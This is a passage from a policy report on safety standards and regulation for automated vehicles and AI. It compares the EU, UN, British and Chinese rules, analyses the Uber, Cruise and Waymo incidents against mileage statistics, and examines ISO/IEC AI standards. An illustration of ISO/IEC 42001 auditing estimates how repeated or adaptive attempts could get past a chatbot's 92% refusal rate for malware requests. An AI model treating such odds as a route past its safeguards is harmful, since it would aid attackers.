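The Commission also defined unreasonable risk, a definition that ISO/TS 5083 leaves to developers. Under the EU rule, risk is unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is weaker than SaFAD's positive risk balance, because a vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver would pass. But the rule is binding, and it came almost three years before ISO's specification.

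A footnote suggests a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours. That is a tenth of the rate Mobileye's engineers assumed for human drivers in 2017, but a hundred times their target for automated cars. The manufacturer can use another measure if it shows that the vehicle adds no unreasonable risk.

No authority could check the figure by testing before approval, since showing it with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. The authority therefore assesses the safety concept, audits the manufacturer's safety management, runs tests in the most relevant traffic scenarios and judges whether the simulations are credible. After approval, the manufacturer must report how the vehicles perform.

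Much of this is process evidence, as in ISO 26262 and UL 4600, but here the authority reads it. The European Commission requires the authority to verify, through spot checks and tests, that the company has put its documented design and processes into practice. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life, even after approval.

The EU has little experience using these powers on a large scale. EU law at first allowed approval only in small series, capped at 1,500 passenger cars of a type a year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removed that cap for automated valet parking, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains, but a car that parks itself is a much easier case than a robotaxi.

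### The UN's global rules

The UN adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles in advance and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the work took roughly ten years.

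Regulation 185 had been adopted but was not yet in force anywhere in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it becomes law six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. The Global Technical Regulation had also been adopted, but each country has to write it into its own law before it takes effect there.

The draft global regulation requires an automated system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). A manufacturer must run a safety management system, build a safety case, test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor its vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records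 that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests.

This is a clear move away from Regulation 157. A committee can list the main dangers of keeping a lane on a motorway because the task is narrow, but it can't do the same for city driving. The drawback is that two approval authorities could read the same safety case and disagree. A guidance document is supposed to make their decisions more consistent, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the document's subjects include criteria for auditing safety management. The document was still a draft, due for review by the experts in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

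Private standards may gain influence through supporting texts of this kind. In autumn 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group received a presentation that proposed regulating AI in vehicles through a management system aligned with standards including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A separate proposal would bring in nine properties of safe data from ISO/PAS 8800, such as accuracy and completeness. Neither proposal is a legal duty so far. But an auditor deciding what counts as adequate training data will probably welcome an existing list, and companies that helped write the list would then have influenced the audit.

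Governments voted on the UN texts, but industry and advocacy groups also took part. The carmakers' international association attended and said it was satisfied with the outcome. The advocacy group Sentient Futures asked for animals to count as road users, and some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to look at the proposal again. Small groups can get a hearing, though they would struggle to match the carmakers over ten years of meetings.

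In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the UN rules as a beginning rather than the "definitive validation of this technology". The rules' most immediate benefit may be legal, since Ullrich and colleagues had found in 2024 that differences between countries' AI rules were an extra obstacle for products meant for several markets.

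### Great Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is more demanding than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

The Act does not define "careful and competent" numerically and leaves the details to the statement. The government called for evidence on these details in June 2025 and planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Until the statement is final, nobody can say whether the phrase will mean a model with reaction times, as in Regulation 157, or a general principle that each company interprets in its safety case.

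The Secretary of State authorises a vehicle for self-driving and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Each vehicle needs a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. Officials can demand information, search premises with a warrant and impose fines. A company can commit a crime by hiding or falsifying safety information. None of these powers depends on whether the company follows an ISO or UL standard.

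### China's mandatory standards

In China, the line between standards and laws is less clear. Standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, while those with the prefix GB/T are recommended. The Chinese versions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are both GB/T standards, so on their own they have about the same status as the originals.

The industry ministry, MIIT, has been preparing mandatory standards for driver-assistance systems and automated driving systems. It published a draft of the driver-assistance standard in September 2025, with a planned start in January 2027. Among other things, the draft requires a car to detect when the driver's hands are off the wheel or eyes are off the road.

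In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, for use on specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing, without waiting for that second standard. As in Europe, the government could approve cars before a complete set of tests existed. Once the mandatory standards apply, though, carmakers will have to meet the standards themselves, which is the clearest case of driving standards that bind directly. Companies can contribute to the drafts, but the state decides the final content.

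### Who can stop a car

| Regime | Permission before use | Inspection | Power to stop or recall | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | None if the car meets existing standards, otherwise an exemption | NHTSA, mostly after sale | NHTSA can order a recall for a safety defect | NHTSA can seek civil penalties |
| EU | A national authority approves the type | The authority or its technical service audits and tests | National authorities and the Commission | Up to €30,000 per vehicle from the Commission, plus national penalties |
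| Great Britain | The Secretary of State authorises the vehicle | Government officials | The Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw authorisation | Yes, and criminal penalties for hiding safety information |
| China | MIIT admits the model | MIIT and approved laboratories | The market regulator can order a recall | Yes |

The UN isn't in the table because it has no inspectors of its own and depends on national authorities.

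The table largely supports the view that enforceability came from powers of approval and recall, not from the standards. The best evidence is that the same private standards were available in the EU and the United States, but the legal requirements differed. A developer in the EU has to submit its safety case to an authority that can refuse approval, while in most of the United States it doesn't have to submit one. D'Agostino and colleagues listed a safety-case requirement as an option for both American states and the federal government, so the difference is a political choice rather than a technical necessity.

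However, a regulator's legal powers don't by themselves define a safe car. NHTSA has a strong power to order recalls, but it must make the case for each defect largely with evidence from cars already on the road. The EU can refuse a vehicle before it reaches the road, partly because it has written down what the vehicle must do.

### When a standard did decide something

Private standards have rarely been what clearly decided a matter, and the best example is a set of definitions, SAE's levels of driving automation. California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles use these levels and start at Level 3. In 2020 Tesla told the state's motor vehicle department that its city-driving software was only Level 2, and the department accepted that the rules did not apply. Tesla therefore needed no permit for the software and did not have to publish the test reports required of its competitors. The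 department later reopened the question.

SAE's levels depend on the designer's intention, so a company's description of its own product largely determined which law covered it. SAE did not write J3016, which defines the levels, for that purpose. A definition can exempt a product from every requirement at once, which critics of regulatory capture may overlook because they usually look for weak safety requirements.

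Court cases provide much less evidence. The nearest example, *Bookout v. Toyota* (Oklahoma, 2013), predates automated driving and involved MISRA C, the car industry's coding guidelines, rather than a driving standard. Expert witnesses criticised the throttle software of a 2005 Camry, partly because it departed from those guidelines. One of them, Philip Koopman, later led the writing of UL 4600. The jury found against Toyota, but juries don't give reasons, and this one had heard plenty of other evidence about the software. The guidelines may therefore have helped the plaintiffs without deciding the case.

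No court has held an automated car unsafe because its maker departed from ISO 26262, SOTIF or UL 4600, or excused a maker because it followed them. Schildbach's 2018 guess that courts would look to ISO 26262 may still prove right. Many disputes settle before a judge or jury can decide them, and settlements set no precedent.

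## What crashes and mileage data showed, 2018 to 2026

Crash records are now good evidence that one company's robotaxis injure people less often than human drivers do, but they don't show whether any safety standard contributed to this. Deaths are too rare to compare between companies, firms seldom have to disclose which standards they follow, and official investigations mostly cover cases where something had already gone wrong.

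### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

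The easiest case is a fleet that never kills anyone. As in the earlier 100-million-kilometre example, 95% confidence requires so much driving that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. With F as the human death rate per mile, that distance is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death during that time would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

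Even a record with no deaths only sets an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a developer would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² deaths, or about 96. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. Under Kalra and Paddock's significance test, a fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing it.

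Less serious outcomes are much easier to measure because there are more of them. The same formulas give:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event needed to beat that rate | Miles needed to estimate the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

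Human crash figures are incomplete because people don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock estimate 103 injuries per 100 million miles after correcting for this, up from the reported 77. A fleet with 90 injuries per 100 million miles would be 17% worse than human drivers by the reported figure, but 13% better by the corrected one. Robotaxi companies have to report nearly every crash, so comparing their counts with uncorrected human figures makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

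### Why process evidence came first

No company was going to test cars for 12 years before carrying its first paying passenger. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety" and would need other methods. The industry already had hazard analysis, simulation and the safety case, all of which produce evidence before launch.

The RAND calculation leaves out that evidence and assumes nothing is known about the car except its mileage. A December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes research on how much safe driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. The amount depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

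Suppose a car is either ten times safer than a human driver or ten times more dangerous, and it drives 10 million miles without a death. If the engineering evidence had left a 10% chance that the car was the dangerous kind, the clean record cuts that to about 4%. If the chance had been 50%, the same record would cut it only to about 25%. Good engineering work before launch can therefore justify more confidence in a car's safety than a great many miles of driving.

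The 10% is the weak point, because it has to come from judging how well the company did its hazard analysis and testing, and nobody has established how closely such judgements track crash rates. Only mileage data could establish that, and the judgements are needed because there is too little of it.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

The fullest account of a process failure is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone. The report covers the first of the three cases here, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018.

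The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never determined her path. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, not merely to reduce the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for nearly a third of the trip.

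The NTSB found no mechanical defect, and the automated system behaved largely as Uber had designed it. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults, was therefore of little use here. SOTIF covers this kind of hazard, but ISO did not publish the first version until ten months later.

What was missing was more basic than either standard. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations did that job on the side, without experience in safety management. In the months before the crash the company had removed two safeguards or left them out:

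- It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving, because the two sets of radar interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.
- It cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras pointed at the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

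The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and traced them to an "inadequate safety culture". It also criticised the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight. A competent hazard analysis would have considered people crossing mid-block, since Uber trained its operators to expect them and its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times without the company fixing the problem.

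In 2015, SAE published voluntary guidelines for road-testing prototypes, which included advice on training and supervising operators. UL 4600 was still a draft when the NTSB issued its report, and the board did not expect it to cover testing comprehensively.

Uber made the corrections itself, under pressure. It stopped testing the day after the crash, Arizona suspended its permission a week later, and the company commissioned internal and external reviews. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had hired an experienced head of safety, put two people back in each car, installed a camera system that warned an operator who looked away, and dropped the one-second delay. Uber had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking because it conflicted with Uber's own radars, so its engineers moved the radars to another frequency and left the braking on.

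In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. A company that has spent months studying a crash should be able to pass a test based on it, so the result is better evidence that Uber fixed that fault than that its cars had become safe in general. The organisational changes may have mattered more, but they are harder to test.

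### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, had far more safety measures than Uber, including a safety management system, a published safety report and a written plan for serious incidents. On 2 October 2023, one of its driverless cars ran over a pedestrian and dragged her along the road.

The main public account of the crash is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with a California regulator. Attached to it is a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. A human driver in a Nissan hit the woman first and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, where the Cruise car struck her at about 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the second collision either.

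The software was responsible for what happened next. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a serious frontal impact and to pull over out of traffic after a milder side impact. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors that helped locate it detected only the woman's raised leg, off to one side, so the software recorded a side impact and had the car pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this.

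A check for mechanical faults finally stopped the car and ended the dragging. One rear wheel was turning differently from the others, the software classified this as a malfunction, and the car made an immediate stop. Exponent, however, found no evidence of a hardware or software fault that had contributed to the incident.

Pulling over is a clear example of what the SaFAD companies called a minimal risk condition, and it is sensible after most crashes. Cruise had considered what the car should do after a collision and had written rules for it, but the rules failed here because they depended on the car correctly locating the person. It is unclear whether Cruise's engineers had underestimated the danger to someone trapped underneath or had never considered that possibility. Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both excluded Cruise's wider safety processes from their work.

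Before the crash, the company had reported no pedestrian injuries in more than five million miles. The record was real, but it was too short to show much about rare accidents. By the RAND method, five million miles without a pedestrian injury can't rule out a rate of one every 1.7 million miles.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Apart from the software's failure, Cruise mishandled its response to the crash. By 3:45 the next morning, an engineer had posted that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met its regulators that day. Its staff planned to play a video of the whole event and wait for questions. In several meetings, a poor internet connection kept the video from playing properly, and nobody mentioned the dragging.

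Cruise had an incident playbook for this sort of emergency, so an auditor checking for an incident plan would have found one. But at least one employee said the team "aborted" it because it was "too manually intensive", and Quinn Emanuel found other evidence supporting this. Over that night and the next day, more than 200 employees joined and left an online "war room", with nobody clearly in charge. A paralegal had the main responsibility for the crash reports to NHTSA, and the first two left out the dragging.

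Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. However, Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Ten months after the report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise paid $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if the company cooperated and ran a safety compliance programme (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, 2024).

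Most of the correction came from regulators using their powers. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company paused its driverless cars everywhere within days. In early November, about a month after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and reported that it had fixed the specific fault with a software update that would have kept the car still.

NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the reporting violations in September 2024, imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required Cruise to report every 90 days for two years on its mileage, software changes and known traffic violations. NHTSA obtained the order only after someone had been badly hurt. Cruise also had to disclose its safety measures and the thresholds at which it would expand or cut back its service. ISO/TS 5083 lets a developer set such criteria for itself. Under the order, Cruise still proposed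 its own measures, but it had to agree on them with NHTSA and show whether it was meeting them.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around such a bus. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year.

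Waymo changed its software, but the district reported that some of the passes happened after the change. The company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The passes had not injured anyone when Waymo filed the recall. The district reported further passes in January 2026, and the NTSB opened its own investigation.

In SOTIF's terms, a stopped school bus was a known scenario from the start, so the search for unknown ones was irrelevant. The later duty to monitor the cars in use, correct what goes wrong and confirm that the correction worked seems to have been present but ineffective. Waymo did respond, but outsiders with cameras on their buses could see that its first response had not been enough.

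They could see it because the law set an outcome requirement, so people could decide whether a car had passed a bus illegally without reading a safety case or arguing about acceptable risk.

### How Waymo's crash rates compare with human drivers'

Waymo has the best crash statistics in the industry. In 2025 its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval, 39% to 99%) and 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections that caused any injury (87% to 99%).

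The first interval is wide because serious injuries are rare, but even its lower end would be a large improvement. The mileage is less than half of the 125 million miles that the RAND table gives for estimating an injury rate to within 20%, but a difference this large can be detected with far less driving. The mileage is still too low to show whether the fleet causes fewer deaths. Over 56.7 million miles, drivers at the national average would cause about 0.6 deaths, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a better than even chance of causing none. By September 2025 Waymo's total had reached 127 million miles, over which average drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths.

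Insurance claims offer a partial check. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a 2024 study of 25.3 million miles, using liability claims instead of crash reports:

| Type of claim | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval, calculated from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

Unreported crashes affect liability claims less, because an injured person has a financial reason to file a claim. Claims against Waymo also largely exclude crashes that other drivers caused, because they depend on whether Waymo's car was at fault. The two studies agree despite this difference, so one odd benchmark is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

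Both studies are open to reasonable objections. Waymo employees wrote the first and helped write the second. The company chooses where and when its cars operate, and for most of this period they carried the public mainly on city streets rather than motorways. The researchers adjusted the human benchmarks for location, but no adjustment can make the trips identical. Human drivers also have older cars on average, and some drive drunk. Swiss Re addressed the difference in car age by making a second comparison with people driving recent models. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injury.

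These objections could plausibly shrink the effect, but only a very large error would reverse it. Waymo has published enough data for outsiders to look for such an error, though a fully independent analysis would still be better.

The averages can also obscure specific risks. The school-bus passes would barely affect either study's results because they caused no collisions, but a fleet can injure far fewer people overall while repeatedly breaking a rule that protects children. Both studies also combine miles from successive versions of the software, so a good long-term average could obscure a dangerous update for some time. The results cover only Waymo and are no evidence that a rival's cars are safe, even if the rival follows exactly the same standards.

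### Useless, insufficient or unmeasured

People disappointed with process standards make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that following the standards makes no difference to safety. The second is that the standards are insufficient, because a company can follow them and still build a dangerous car. The third is that nobody has measured their effect.

The Uber case is evidence against the claim that process standards are useless. Most of what the NTSB found missing was process, including someone to assess risks, a safety plan, and supervision that people actually carried out. It also found plausible links between those gaps and the death. For example, Uber had disabled the automatic braking that would probably have saved the pedestrian. But the NTSB examined only a case that ended in a crash. Other developers may have had similar gaps and been lucky, and the investigation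 had no comparison group that could reveal them.

The Cruise crash partly supports the claim that conforming to standards isn't enough. Cruise had documented rules for what its cars should do after a collision, and a playbook for its staff, and both failed on the same night, which shows that having a process isn't enough. But neither published investigation assessed Cruise against ISO 26262, SOTIF or UL 4600, so the crash can't tell us whether full conformity with them is enough. A single crash would be weak evidence in any case, since no standard can rule out every crash.

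Waymo's low injury rate can't settle the matter either, because it could result from a rigorous safety process, better sensors, more money and years of practice, or a cautious choice of streets. A company with all these advantages would probably have good paperwork too, so a simple correlation between conformity with standards and safety would be hard to interpret.

The evidence here best supports the remaining claim, that the standards' effect is unmeasured. Measuring it would first require knowing who conforms, which is hard to establish when UL 4600 assessments can stay private and ISO/TS 5083 exempts older systems.

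Comparing a fleet that follows a standard with one that doesn't would also take a lot of driving. If the standard cut injuries by 20%, and the fleet without it injured people at the human rate, each fleet would have to drive about 460 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. If the standard halved injuries, each would need about 60 million miles. Fleets as safe as Waymo's would need several times more, because they have fewer injuries to count. Even then, the study would compare only two companies, which would differ in many ways besides the standard.

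Researchers could learn more by counting more frequent events, such as hard braking or traffic violations, or by following the same company before and after it adopts a standard. But event counts are easy to distort. California requires developers to report how often their test cars' automated systems disengage, and the NTSB noted the criticism that a company could improve its figure by keeping the software engaged in riskier situations. A cautious company that disengaged early would look worse.

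Government rules have had little more scrutiny. When the NTSB compared the states' approaches in 2019, it found no comprehensive study of whether any of them improved safety. It still recommended that NHTSA require safety assessments from developers and evaluate them, because it considered a minimum check better than none. By then, 16 companies had submitted a voluntary assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California.

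## ISO/IEC standards for AI management and risk, 2017 to 2026

A developer can keep its UL 4600 assessment private, but companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the main international AI standard, tend to advertise their certification. The certificate shows that outside auditors have checked how the company manages its AI work, but it doesn't show how safe the company's models are. The driving standards have the same gap between process and outcome.

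### The committee behind the AI standards

ISO and IEC write general AI standards in subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of their joint committee on information technology. The joint committee proposed SC 42 in 2017, and the subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat.

SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO counted 31 voting countries, 16 observing countries and six published documents. By September 2025, the committee had 49 voting countries, 26 observing countries, 40 published documents and 61 active projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Five working groups cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, applications and computing methods. Six more, run jointly with other committees, cover subjects such as testing and functional safety.

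| Document | Published | Can a company be audited against it? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | February 2023 | No, it gives guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management system | December 2023 | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, AI and functional safety | January 2024 | No, it only informs |
| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | May 2025 | No, it gives guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42006, rules for certifiers | July 2025 | Yes, but it applies to the auditors |

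In October 2020, SC 42 set up a formal link with the road-vehicle subcommittee responsible for ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults in cars (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

A management-system standard sets rules for how an organisation runs itself. The best-known one in computing is ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, and SC 42 designed ISO/IEC 42001 to follow the same approach, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025). Both a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and the company that trained the tool's model can use ISO/IEC 42001.

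The requirements follow a plan-do-check-act cycle. The company first decides which of its activities the system covers, sets an AI policy and objectives, and assesses its risks. It then carries out the plan and keeps records. Internal auditors and senior managers check the results, and the company corrects any problems they find before starting again.

The planning stage includes an impact assessment, which looks at possible consequences for individuals, groups and society. Without it, a company's risk assessment could concentrate on lawsuits and lost customers. The company must document the impact assessment's results and consider them when it assesses its risks, but it doesn't have to publish them.

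An annex lists 38 controls, covering subjects such as data quality, testing, monitoring and information for users. A company compares its own controls with this list and explains in a "statement of applicability" which ones it has included or left out. It can leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

To be certified, the company hires a certification body that a national accreditation body has checked. The auditors review the company's documents, then visit or interview staff to see whether they follow them. They normally return every year and repeat the full audit every three years. This is more outside scrutiny than UL 4600 requires.

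### One requirement, from clause to evidence

Control A.6.2.4 requires a company to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system, and to specify criteria for using those measures. Suppose a company wants to stop its chatbot from helping people write malicious software. The company and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the standard:

| Step in ISO/IEC 42001 | What the company does | What the auditor looks at |
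|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Rates help with malware as a high risk | The risk register and the criteria behind the rating |
| Choose controls | Includes testing before release | The statement of applicability |
| Define the test | Requires the model to refuse 90% of 500 malicious requests | The written procedure and who approved it |
| Carry it out | Records 460 refusals, or 92%, and releases the model | The test log and approval for a sample of releases |
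| Check and correct | Finds an earlier release with no test log and retrains staff | The internal audit report and proof of the correction |

The company could pass this part of the audit. If it had released the model after a score of 85% without a documented reason, the auditor should have recorded a failure to conform. This kind of audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its own rules when a deadline approaches. Uber had no formal safety plan before the Tempe crash, and such an audit would have had a good chance of exposing that.

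But the company chose the 90% target itself. The standard sets no minimum score or number of test questions, so a rival that required only 50% could also conform if that fitted its own risk criteria and it kept proper records. With 500 questions, a score of 92% is consistent with a true refusal rate between about 89% and 94%, so the model might not meet the company's target.

A 92% refusal rate wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker either. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Attempts on the same model aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than that.

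### Who holds a certificate

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, which Roberts and Ziosi cite as one sign that companies are starting to use the standard. Amazon's cloud division had announced a certificate in November 2024 for four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Microsoft has a certificate for its 365 Copilot assistant.

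Amazon's certificate covers how Amazon manages Bedrock, so it is no evidence of how another company trained a model that customers reach through Bedrock. Even when a certificate's scope includes a model's developer, the auditors have certified a management system rather than a particular model, so the certificate can stay valid while the company replaces the model several times. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees saw this as a practical advantage, because a certificate for one language model could soon lose its value.

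The first certificates also came before the rules for issuing them were complete. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what auditors of AI management systems must know and do, appeared 19 months after 42001. Until then, certifiers relied mainly on the general rules for auditing management systems. SC 42's guidance on impact assessment came 17 months after 42001, and its guide to implementing 42001 was still at an early stage in June 2026. A certificate from 2024 may therefore reflect less consistent auditing than a newer one, though nobody has published a comparison.

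### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds on risk

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO's general guidance on risk management, ISO 31000, to AI. It describes how an organisation can identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and its annexes list AI-specific sources of risk, such as opaque models, poor training data and a high degree of automation. An engineer could use the list much like UL 4600's prompts, to check for overlooked risks.

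ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly than the car standards do, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO 26262 defines it as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Under the ISO 31000 definition, a late product launch and a user's death can both appear in the same risk register. A responsible company will not treat them as equals, but the definition doesn't stop it from weighing one against the other.

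*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared international risk standards with frontier developers' own safety frameworks. It found the international standards systematic, but not designed for frontier AI, too slow to keep up with it, and often abstract. For example, ISO/IEC 23894 doesn't name the level of biological or cyber capability at which a developer should stop.

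### AI in safety functions

A safety function is the part of a machine that keeps it from hurting people, such as the brake that stops a lift from falling. SC 42 approved a project on AI in safety functions in April 2020 and published the resulting report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, 45 months later. The report covers three situations: AI that works inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

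The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards can fully cover Class I, but Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody has identified adequate methods. This classification is more useful than the older IEC 61508's recommendation against AI, because engineers can use it to see which systems might qualify with more work.

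For a factory robot with a learned controller, the easiest solution is often to keep AI out of the safety function. A light curtain, a row of beams that cuts the power when someone interrupts it, can protect workers whatever the controller does. A large language model would probably belong in Class III, and this solution is much harder to apply to it because no equally simple device can recognise dangerous advice about chemistry.

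Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it can't require anything. In April 2023, SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a successor that would contain requirements. This successor became the three-part ISO/IEC TS 22440. In June 2026, ISO listed all three parts as committee drafts whose comment period had closed. That was 74 months after the TR 5469 project began, slightly longer than the 70 months between the carmakers' white paper and ISO/TS 5083.

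### ISO/PAS 8800, where cars and AI meet

In December 2024, without waiting for TS 22440, the road-vehicle subcommittee published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification on AI in road vehicles. It connects the histories of automated-driving and AI standards by extending ISO 26262 and SOTIF to components trained on data.

For a camera system that detects pedestrians, the developer starts with a safety requirement for the whole vehicle, such as avoiding people in the road, and assigns part of it to the AI component. Engineers then describe the conditions the component will face, work out which errors could cause harm, and set testable requirements, such as how often the detector may miss someone within 40 metres at night. Other requirements apply to the training data, since a detector trained on hardly any images of wheelchair users is unlikely to recognise them reliably. Testing usually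 reveals new weaknesses, so the engineers revise the requirements and repeat the work. They then argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they keep monitoring the component in use.

Choosing the right thing to measure is difficult. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one image out of 100, and this is dangerous only if it misses the same person five times in a row. If the misses were independent, this would happen once in 10 billion sequences (0.01⁵). In practice, misses cluster. If the detector never recognises one person in 1,000, perhaps because of dark clothing, five misses in a row are 10 million times more common. The score per image could still be the same, so a requirement based only on single images would not reveal the problem.

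ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers a method for finding such problems, but leaves them to decide what miss rate is acceptable, how much data is enough and which tests to run. Connected Automated Driving's *2025 Gaps and Recommendations* (2025) found that the industry still lacked both clear metrics for AI performance under real-world uncertainty and standard ways to validate AI on the road. A project on metrics for AI safety in vehicles was at the preliminary stage.

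A developer who adapts a general model to a specific task has to test the finished component again with data from that task, even if somebody else has already checked the original model. Ullrich and colleagues explain that adapting the model changes its internal weights, which makes the earlier validation obsolete.

The method also depends on having a vehicle-level requirement to start from. Engineers know what a pedestrian detector is for and can describe the roads where it will operate. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know the purpose or operating conditions for most of its users, so it would have to invent a top-level requirement before it could derive anything from it.

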